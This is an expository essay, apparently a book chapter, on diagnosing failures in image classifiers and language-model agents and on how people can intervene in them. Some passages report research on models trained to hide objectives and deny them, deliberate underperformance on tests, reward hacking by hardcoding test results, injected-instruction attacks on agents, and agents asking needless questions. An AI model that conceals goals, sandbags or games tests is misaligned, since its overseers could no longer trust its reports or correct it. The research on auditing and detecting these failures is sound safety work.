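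Engineers can check for this property with an algorithm if they have a suitable model of the system. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2009) reviews several such algorithms and notes that the general question reduces to checking diagnosability within a given bound. But engineers often don't consider diagnosability explicitly when they design a system. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) criticizes the practice of designing the controller and the diagnostic equipment separately, since the choice of controller can affect which faults are diagnosable, and proposes designing the two together.

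### What a trained network lacks

Reiter's method starts from a description of what each component should do. For a neural network, the obvious description is the arithmetic that each unit performs. When the imagined fracture classifier that learned to rely on a hospital's tag misses a fracture in an image without the tag, every unit has done this arithmetic correctly. The observations are consistent with all the components being normal, so under this description the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that no component is faulty.

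One could instead treat the whole network as a single component that should report a fracture whenever the bone is broken. The diagnosis would then be that the network is faulty, which the engineer already knew. She needs a description somewhere in between that specifies what a particular unit or layer should produce for this X-ray, but nobody wrote one because nobody designed the units.

She can read every activation in the network, as if the circuit had a sensor on every wire. But if a unit in the twelfth layer has an activation of 0.7, she has no correct value to compare it with. De Kleer and colleagues describe diagnosis as finding out how a correctly designed system has departed from its design. The classifier has not departed from any design, because training made it rely on the tag.

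She can get further by diagnosing the training process, whose parts do have known functions. The labels should match the images, the program should load the weights that training produced, and the images in use should resemble the training images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) similarly classifies bugs as defects in the training data, in the model's weights, or in the inputs the model receives later. Spurious signals are defects in the training data, and they are common in practice. A network that Badgeley and colleagues trained in 2019 to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, another network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

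The researchers who presented the wolf example had a good idea of what they were looking for, but the example made many people think that explanation methods were good tools for finding such faults.

### Can people spot a faulty classifier from a heatmap?

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by creating faults on purpose. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background, and correctly classified 97% of pictures that showed only sky or bamboo. The researchers then produced heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with the pattern expected from a network that looks only at the background. The similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, so the heatmaps did reflect the fault.

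They were much less useful for finding mislabelled training images. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the pictures and retrained the network. The heatmap for a mislabelled picture closely resembled the one from a network that had learned the same picture with its correct label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods also produced heatmaps that didn't depend on the weights in the network's later layers, so they could not reveal any damage there.

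In the next part of the study, 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures of dogs, the breeds the classifier predicted, and heatmaps made by one of three methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). Then they rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale.

A classifier that worked properly got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods. The classifier trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1, but the participants' stated reasons show that they mostly relied on its predictions and paid little attention to the heatmaps. The classifier that relied on backgrounds got 2, 2 and 3, and some participants still recommended it. Most of those who did had noticed that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they weren't sure that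 this showed a fault.

### Signals that nobody suspects

An engineer who inspects a classifier before a hospital uses it often has a harder task than these testers, because she doesn't know what kind of signal to look for and the images she inspects may not contain it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

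To be sure that a network really relied on the signal, they took images that the network did not assign to that class, added the signal, and counted how often the answer changed:

score = P(network answers j with the signal | network did not answer j without it)

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. They called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. So, unlike an engineer in a hospital, they knew which networks were faulty and why.

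The heatmap tests for the hospital tag covered three situations. In the first, the researchers showed the spurious networks images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marks only the tag. The similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, which is moderate to high by the study's rule of thumb, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. In another, they showed the same kind of image to normal networks, which ignored the tag, and the heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.41 to 0.81 to the same ideal. An engineer who relied on these heatmaps might well have blamed a tag that made no difference. Guided Backpropagation, the method that was best at marking the tag in the spurious networks, was also the most prone to such false alarms.

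In the third comparison the images had no tag, as they might when nobody knows about the signal. The researchers compared the heatmaps of spurious networks with those of normal ones and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to the fault. The results support this less clearly than the researchers suggest. For three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which counts as weak, so the spurious networks' heatmaps did look different. However, an engineer usually has only one network, with no normal one to compare it to. Even if she had both, a heatmap cannot mark a tag that isn't in the image.

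None of the attribution methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. Concept scores revealed a network's reliance on the tag or the stripes if somebody tested for exactly that concept. They produced fewer false alarms but also did poorly on the blur. The third kind of explanation ranked the training images using influence functions. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images had it too, but someone has to pick the right test image first.

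The study ended with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5, this time for whether they would recommend using them. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or, in the control condition, only the classifier's predictions. These are the median ratings that Adebayo and colleagues report:

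| What participants saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the spurious classifier. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Explanations did help a little, because participants without a warning rated the spurious classifier 4 if they saw only predictions and 3 if they saw any kind of explanation. But a 3 meant they were undecided, and participants who saw influential training images were just as undecided about the sound classifier.

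The participants could judge the classifier only from what the researchers showed them. They couldn't cover part of an image to see how the output changed, as an engineer could. The ratings measure whether people noticed that something was wrong, which is only the first part of diagnosis. So the study is good evidence that looking at explanations is a poor way to discover an unknown signal, but weaker evidence about what a determined engineer could achieve with the same methods and more time.

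Both studies are now several years old and concern image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues doubted whether the results would carry over to other kinds of data, but other work from the period supported the results for images. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues found attribution methods ineffective for signals that are not plainly visible, and Nguyen and colleagues found in a large user study that heatmaps helped people no more than seeing similar training images did.

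### What people have to know already

It matters so much whether people suspect a signal because an explanation method has access only to the network. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, made this point formally. Write f(x) for the correct answer to an input x, and g(x) for the network's answer. The network is wrong wherever

f(x) ≠ g(x)

An explanation method calculates its explanation from g, so people can learn from it how g behaves, but it provides no independent information about f. To recognise an error, people need their own knowledge of the task, such as where the prostate is in a scan or that dark areas may be tumours. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge human intuition, and they proved that without assumptions about it, explanations can't improve people's understanding of a network's errors.

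In Reiter's terms, an explanation adds to the observations, but people have to supply the description of how the system should behave. Most people know that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with the age of a bone, so they are suspicious of a heatmap that highlights the tag. They are less likely to have an opinion on whether background sharpness should matter. Warning them about a spurious signal gives them part of the description, since they then know that the network should not be using that signal.

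Chen and colleagues also ran experiments that controlled what participants could know about the task. Participants agreed with the network's answers more often when they could not use their intuitions, and when the explanation matched their intuitions. The second finding is a little worrying for diagnosis, because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. The experiments support the theory but, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, do not directly test its main theorems.

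This theory also helps identify what explanation methods are good for. An engineer who already suspects the tag can compute heatmaps for images that contain it and for the class it accompanied in training, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend for visible signals. Given the false alarms, she should then cover the tag and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Searching for spurious signals by experiment

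Covering up parts of an image can also replace the heatmaps altogether. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar had much more success with this approach in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021). They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. A classifier trained on it found 86.6% of the tennis rackets in photographs that also showed a person, but only 41.2% in photographs without a person.

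Their method, SPIRE, removes the people from the photographs that contain both objects and counts how often the classifier changes its answer about the racket, which happened 63% of the time. SPIRE repeats this for every pair of objects and lists the strongest patterns first. A user then decides which patterns are spurious and which are legitimate.

When Plumb and colleagues removed the player from one photograph, the classifier no longer found the racket, and when they removed the racket instead, it still reported one. A heatmap for this photograph could have misled the user, because it suggested that the classifier was not relying on the player.

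SPIRE then retrains the classifier on altered photographs. One of its simpler cases shows how this works. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs, of which 90 show a racket and a person, 90 show neither, 10 show only a racket and 10 only a person. A classifier can do well on these by looking for people. SPIRE adds 160 altered copies, on average 40 of each of these kinds:

- photographs of both, with the person removed
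- photographs of both, with the racket removed
- photographs of neither, with a racket added
- photographs of neither, with a person added

There are now 90 photographs in each of the four groups, so the presence of a person doesn't help predict whether there is a racket. The mixture matters because SPIRE may remove an object by covering it with a grey box. If it only covered people next to rackets, every grey box would appear with a racket, and the classifier could learn to use the boxes to detect rackets.

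Classifiers that Plumb and colleagues retrained with SPIRE relied less on the spurious objects than classifiers corrected by earlier methods, and they were more accurate on photographs where those objects were no help. They also did better on two other collections of photographs without further training.

This doesn't contradict the studies by Adebayo and colleagues, because the task was different. Their participants had to look at individual explanations, guess what each one meant, and decide whether the guesses formed a pattern. SPIRE changes the image, observes the effect on the answer, and summarizes many such experiments in one percentage that is easy to interpret. Nobody has to suspect a particular object in advance, since SPIRE tries every outlined object. Its main limitation is that it depends on those outlines, so it would miss a blurred background or the contrast of a particular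 X-ray machine, though Plumb and colleagues do extend the method to a few cases without outlines. The user still has to know enough about the task to tell a spurious pattern from a legitimate one, as Chen and colleagues would expect.

Reiter set aside diagnosis from experience because he wanted a theory that worked without it. For trained networks, diagnosis from experience is often the best method available. People know from past failures that tags, scanners, backgrounds and wrong labels cause trouble, and they can test for each of them, but a cause that nobody has identified before is much harder to find.

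### How many explanation systems diagnose failures?

Explanation methods might help more with diagnosis if they had been designed for it, but few seem to have been. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review the research that followed the explainable AI programme begun in 2016 by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They argue that the field has failed in its main aim of giving users well-founded trust in opaque systems, though they accept that its tools are useful for debugging. Their evidence includes *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, a review of 34 explanation systems by Hoffman and colleagues (2023).

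The review rated each system by how far it helped users to work out for themselves how the AI behaves. At level 1, a system shows which features the AI looked at. Levels 2 and 3 add examples of its successes and failures, and level 4 gives the rules by which it decides. Level 5 is the diagnosis of failures, where the system tells users why the AI got things wrong. At level 6 users can explore what would change the AI's answers, and at level 7 they can also give feedback that improves the AI and its explanations. Each system received only the highest level it reached. Its individual scores add up as follows:

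| Level | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Features | 9 |
| 2. Examples of successes | 3 |
| 3. Examples of failures | 2 |
| 4. The AI's reasoning | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | 2 |

(The review's own summary puts 11 reports at the top two levels, which doesn't match these scores.)

None of the 34 systems scored at level 5. Only one, a tool for analysing accidents involving self-driving vehicles, offered a diagnosis by explaining why the vehicle's AI had failed. It received a 6 because it also let users change the scenario and see what would happen. By these scores, level 5 is the most underused level, although Afroogh and colleagues describe level 7 that way.

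The zero makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was. The 12 systems at level 6 let users try out changes or showed them what a change would do, and users could sometimes find the cause of a failure that way, as the engineer did by covering the tag. The sample is also small and comes from a search covering 2019 to 2021. In 2023 the reviewers already suspected that more systems would reach level 5.

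Still, the definition of level 5 suggests why so few systems reached it. Hoffman and colleagues expect a diagnosis to identify which rule or constraint the AI violated in a particular case. This is possible for a program with explicit rules, but for most neural networks somebody would first have to work out what the rules should be. It is also hard to know whether the existing explanations helped anyone, because only 11 of the 165 papers that the reviewers started with reported experiments with human participants.

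## Diagnosing language models and agents

The fracture classifier can go wrong only by missing a fracture or reporting one that isn't there. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes text, which can be wrong in far more ways. It may cite a source that doesn't exist, flatter the user, or write a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Nobody can list all these failures in advance, and often there is no single correct text to compare the output with. However, people can ask a language model about itself, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer.

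Many language models now work as agents. Software lets them take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and feeds the results back to them, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, unlike a program that crashes. An early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. If several agents share a task, the one that gives the wrong answer may not have made the mistake. *CoLFA* (2026) looked at two collections of failed runs in which the decisive error was a decision. In 65.3% of cases in one collection and 36.8% in the other, the agent that made this error was not the one that gave the final output.

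### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

It is hard to measure how well people find unknown flaws, because nobody knows which ones they missed. One solution is for one team to plant a flaw and others to look for it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) called this an auditing game, and suggested that progress in the game might show progress in using interpretability to make AI safe. Olah, an interpretability researcher, confirmed that the post described his views fairly accurately. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, wanted to know how successful the auditors had been since. Filan mainly doubted whether people could understand powerful systems at all, since Olah's team had been inspecting neurons and weights by hand.

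Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the trainers intended, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So people can sometimes diagnose a flaw that a model has been trained to hide, although four teams and one model are too few to establish which methods work best. The investigators' level of access to the model may matter a great deal. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access (sending text to a model and reading its replies) was not enough to identify them.

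Human teams can't play the same auditing game twice, because they would already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the auditor's job to an AI agent and built a large set of models for it to investigate.

### Which tools help an auditor?

AuditBench is a set of models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to confess to it. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everybody else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour was trained in two ways, either with example conversations or with documents that describe a fictional model behaving like that. Each version was then trained not to confess, using two different methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

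The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
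| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the target model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. For example, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the model's reply. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many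 varied prompts for them. Without that help, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Tools that read or change activations were less useful. They helped with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% across five such tools. But with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone. How the target model was trained often affected success more than the choice of tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations.

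A tool can provide the right evidence and still not lead to a diagnosis because, as with heatmaps, it is easier to check a suspicion than to think of the right one. One target cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A tool that splits activations into interpretable features found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

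An investigator can succeed in AuditBench by guessing the hidden behaviour without identifying what in the training or the weights produced it. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, since narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces in the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the tools.

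### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The simplest way to diagnose a language model is to ask it what is wrong, but its answers can be false. The AuditBench models often admitted to their hidden behaviours before they were trained not to confess, but rarely did afterwards. Steering them towards honesty made things worse, because they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. A confession is therefore worth checking, but neither a confession nor a denial is conclusive.

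Written reasoning looks more promising because nobody has to ask for a confession. Suppose a doctor gives a model a multiple-choice question about a patient, and then gives it the same question with a note that a senior colleague favours answer B. If the model now switches to B, the note probably influenced it. The doctor can then check whether the reasoning mentions the note. Over many such questions, the rate of omission is

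P(reasoning does not mention the note | the note changed the answer)

The condition after the bar matters because, if the note made no difference, the model left out nothing relevant by not mentioning it. The rate also applies only to notes of this kind, since a model might mention a colleague's opinion but not the order in which the answers appear.

Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* cites earlier studies as showing that written reasoning often fails to reflect a model's internal computation. A model asked why it gave an answer may construct a justification afterwards. Written reasoning can therefore suggest a cause but can't rule one out. If the model writes that the colleague's opinion was decisive, the doctor can test this by removing the note. But the note may have decided the answer even if the model mentions only the patient's symptoms.

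Models are also poor at checking their own reasoning. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own thoughts and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Engineers who want a model to review its reasoning may get better results by presenting that reasoning as coming from another source.

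Text is better evidence when later steps depend on it, because it is then part of what produces the answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. Anyone who compares the two messages can find the error without knowing why the agent misread the result.

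### Which agent, and which step?

Most agent failures are harder to trace, partly because there is so much to read. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure. Sometimes they had to visit the same websites as an agent to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

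Their definition of a decisive error depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the run, and let τ′ be the run as it would have gone if agent i had acted correctly at step t. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one is decisive. For example, if an agent misspells a name in a search, corrects it in the next step, and later copies the wrong date from a page into the answer, only the wrong date is decisive.

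Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for these errors. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain it. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2%. The step result is only slightly better than picking a step at random, which would have been right about 11.6% of the time on the same average. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had accuracy close to zero.

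They were still useful for finding patterns over many runs. In one system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. A developer could work on that agent first without trusting the diagnosis of any particular run.

Methods improved a great deal by autumn 2026. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how information passes from one step to another, and try to separate the step that introduced an error from those that merely repeated it. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Guo and colleagues check the points where one agent uses another's result, and ask whether it used the result faithfully. The table shows how often each method found the exact step when it did not know the right answer to the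 task:

| Method | One carefully designed system (58 runs) | Automatically generated teams (126 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Best of the three methods from 2025 | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31.0% | 54.0% |

The two newer methods are about equally good, differing by a single run on the 58 runs. It is less clear how much of the progress comes from the methods themselves. Guo and colleagues used Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of options. Given the whole log and no other help, Jev found the right step in 24.1% and 50.0% of the runs. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model that had found it in only about 5% and 16% of the runs when given the whole log, so their method made a much larger difference. Neither group tested its method on the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

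Planted errors are again easier to find. Guo and colleagues also tested their method on runs of the carefully designed system, Magentic-One, after other researchers had inserted one error into each run. The method found the right step in 80.9% of these runs, compared with 31.0% of the same system's natural failures. The length of the runs may explain part of the gap, since accuracy on the planted errors fell to 56.1% in runs of more than seven steps.

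For some tasks, developers can supply a description of correct behaviour, which was one of the things missing for the fracture classifier. *AgentRx* (2026) derives constraints from an organisation's policies and the specifications of an agent's tools, then looks for steps that violate them. If a policy requires an agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an address, a program can find the run where the agent didn't do so. The study found such constraints useful on a collection of 170 failed runs. They help less when an agent follows every rule but misunderstands the question.

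### When more than one step is to blame

Finding the exact step is difficult partly because people disagree about which step it is. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 220 failed runs and initially agreed less about which step was at fault than about which agent was. The paper also uses a different rule from Zhang and colleagues for identifying the decisive error. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. The first agent made the decisive error under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because a correct fact at that point would have saved the run. Under the newer rule, the fact-checking agent made it, because the system could still have recovered until then.

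Both answers can be useful to a developer, who might make the first agent more accurate or the checker stricter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats finding the origin of an error and finding the decisive step as separate questions. The origin is the run's earliest departure from the right course that led to the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and accepts several diagnoses of the same failure, with the experts' reasons for each. Reiter's theory also allowed several diagnoses, but a further measurement could often rule some out. No measurement can decide between the first agent and the checker, because people already agree on what both did.

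Incomplete logs are a simpler cause of some disagreement. The logs in Zhang and colleagues' collection record what each agent produced but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of these runs from the logs. In their own collection, which keeps the inputs and the system's settings, the best method that only read the logs found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and settings, the same method found the right step in about 17%. Keeping full records is probably the easiest way for anyone who runs agents to make them more accessible.

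### Reading the log or running it again

A complete log shows only what happened, but whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened if it had been corrected. The experts who labelled Zhang and colleagues' runs used their judgement to decide this. Liao and colleagues ask a language model to judge it, without correcting the step and continuing the run. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about what a correction would have achieved.

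Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how records can be misread. They examined tests in which attackers hid instructions in the material agents read, to try to make the agents do something unsafe. The instructions came through the response of an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of all the test tasks, so the high share among successful attacks is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data did not show that either route was more dangerous.

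They argue that a claim about why an agent failed should rest on an experiment. An engineer would restore the system to its state just before the suspected step, change only what she suspects, and let the agent continue. Chen and colleagues had a system that could do this, and rerunning the suspected steps raised their accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. This was a small gain for a good deal of extra work, and the figures again measure only agreement with the experts.

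Restoring the state is also easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested it on a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored each one several times, and compared the copies with the original run. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

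An engineer who only compared the copies would have thought her experiment was sound. Still, the differences never changed the final grade in this test, and nobody has measured how much they matter when a language model makes the decisions. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's computers. In that case, the engineer has to run both versions many times and compare how often they fail.

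*CARE* (2026) applies the same idea to customer-service agents. After a failure, the developers rerun the case where they can, and vary the model, its instructions and its tools separately. Suppose an agent tells a customer that an order doesn't exist. If the failure continues with another model and with older instructions but stops when the developers repair the order database, they should not change the model, because training it on this case might teach it to work around a broken database. When the tests do not isolate a cause, the developers label the failure as having several causes or an unknown cause. This is sensible because a wrong diagnosis could lead them to damage a part that works.

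### What looking inside the model adds

Experiments on a whole system can show that the model is responsible for a mistake, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says, "Ship the draft addressed to Sam," and the agent asks which draft the user means, although there is only one. The obvious diagnosis is that the model wrongly takes the request to be ambiguous.

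To test this, they trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. One detected whether the model was about to ask a question, and the other whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the five model families they studied, the second probe showed that the activations correctly represented the request as clear, even when the model went on to ask a question. Changing this representation did not affect whether the model asked. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the internal representation of the request was different when the model asked needless questions.

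Training all five models to recognise ambiguity better would target an ability that already works in four of them. This was not apparent from the agents' questions, so looking at the activations improved the diagnosis. However, the evidence comes from a small artificial task, and only five of the thirteen model families considered were suitable for the study. Only one of those five had a different cause, which is not much to generalise from.

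The same researchers had first chosen another failure, in which agents repeated a question the user had already answered. Three models did this 45% to 67% of the time. The failure disappeared when the program around the model included the model's previous question in its input. The cause was outside the model's weights, so it makes sense to try simple changes like this before searching the weights.

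Activations can also help with long logs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read the record of a failed run and used the model's activations to find the faulty step. The raw activations for that step looked much like those for other steps, so the researchers trained a further network to bring out the differences. With this network, the method beat the best alternative tested by 9.19 percentage points on Zhang and colleagues' carefully designed system and by 5.65 on the generated teams. The activations belong to the model that reads the log, not to the agents that failed, so they help find the step but don't reveal what went wrong inside the agent.

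*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large November 2026 review by Barez, Wu and colleagues, asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It argues that behavioural tests do not reliably detect sophisticated failures, such as a model that behaves well only during training or testing. Internal evidence might distinguish this model from one that behaves well in general. But the review leaves open whether current methods are good enough to do so, and lists false confidence from partial understanding among their risks. In AuditBench, tools that read activations helped least with the models trained most strongly to conceal their behaviour, which supports this caution.

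### A proposal for people who are not AI specialists

Nearly all of these methods are for engineers, but the research agenda by Barez, at the University of Oxford, is meant for experts in other fields. The earlier example of the traveller with a suspected lung infection comes from this agenda. In another of its examples, a model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in the patient's age group. When the family doctor asks why, the system reports, in medical terms, the association that the model relied on. The doctor replies that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different.

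An AI agent would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internal parts and look for the ones responsible. It would compare several ways of changing them, predict the side effects, and make a permanent change. Finally, it would check the result and report back. The doctor would not need to know anything about neural networks.

Barez presents this as a programme of eight research questions, not a finished system. The plan divides the work of diagnosis sensibly, because the doctor knows the patient and the system has access to the activations. As Chen, Feng and colleagues argued about image classifiers, an explanation can reveal an error only to someone who knows enough about the task. But the plan depends on an AI agent that can choose the right tools and interpret noisy results, and the investigator in AuditBench often failed to do this. Making each correction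 permanent is also dangerous, because a doctor's mistake could affect every later patient in that group.

The agenda does propose a good test of its explanations, which is whether experts who see them catch more of the model's errors and decide faster. User satisfaction would not count, so an explanation that persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis would fail even if the doctor found it clear and helpful.

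## Intervention: the points at which a system can be changed

Barez's agenda would turn a doctor's objection about one patient into a permanent change to the model, in an attempt to repair it. A doctor often needs much less, and it may be enough to override the model by ignoring its diagnosis and treating the patient for something else. People can intervene at many points, from the off switch to the training data. Anyone who uses the system can intervene at some of them, but others are open only to people who have the model's weights.

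### Override and repair

Herrmann builds his account of intervenability on much the same distinction. He uses "intervention" for an exceptional, temporary change, after which the automated system takes over again, and "reconfiguration" for a lasting one. His simplest example is an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and a reconfiguration if it affects every later cup. His interventions are overrides in the sense used here. A reconfiguration is a repair only if its purpose is to stop a failure, and someone may weaken the coffee just because they prefer it that way.

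It can be important for a system to resume control by itself after an override. Many trucks have a braking assistant to prevent rear-end collisions, but it may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just in front of the truck. Some drivers therefore switch it off near junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again. If drivers press the button at every junction, the manufacturer should consider reconfiguring the assistant, for example with software that recognises junctions from the truck's location and sounds a warning there instead of braking. He therefore wants systems to record every override.

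Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, and above all by how much people have to plan. A car that parks itself and a program that predicts when a pump will fail illustrate the first four:

1. The driver stops the car until a group of preschoolers has passed. The plant's operator ignores a warning that a pump needs replacing.
2. The driver steers by hand for a while to keep the car off the unprotected ground around a tree. The operator might change the date of the replacement.
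3. The driver tells the car to turn at a greater distance from obstacles, just this once. The operator temporarily raises the limit above which fluctuations in pressure count as a sign of a defect.
4. The operator experiments, for example by checking whether past warnings that proved correct would still have appeared with the higher limit.
5. People set a change for a limited period in the future, such as less watering in the garden for several days.
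6. People change several linked processes and have to consider how these affect each other, as when they delay a number of household appliances until the sun is out.

He derived these levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions, and did not measure the effort. The order is doubtful in places, since steering a car by hand can be harder than changing one number. The scale also leaves out the work of deciding to intervene. Ignoring a warning takes almost no effort, but someone has to know enough about pumps to judge that ignoring it is safe.

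Raising the limit for a day is an override and raising it for good is a reconfiguration, although the operator types the same number. The same is true of most technical methods. A company can alter a model's activations for an afternoon or for as long as it offers the model, and it can load edited weights for a single test. The method alone therefore doesn't settle whether a change is an override or a repair. The table describes the usual case for each point of intervention:

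| Intervention | Who can usually do it | How soon it acts | How far it reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Its operator | Seconds to hours | Everything it was doing | Restart it |
| Reject an output | Whoever receives it | At once | One case | Accept it after all |
| Change the input or instructions | Users, or the company that deploys the system | With the next output | One case, or all users | Restore the old text |
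| Add outside rules | Whoever runs the surrounding software | On installation | Every case the rule covers | Remove the rule |
| Steer activations | Whoever can alter the running model | With the next word | Every output while it is on | Set the strength to zero |
| Edit weights | Whoever holds the weights | Minutes | The chosen fact and anything that overlaps with it | Subtract the edit |
| Retrain on changed data | Whoever holds the weights, data and hardware | Hours to months | Possibly all behaviour | Reload a saved copy |
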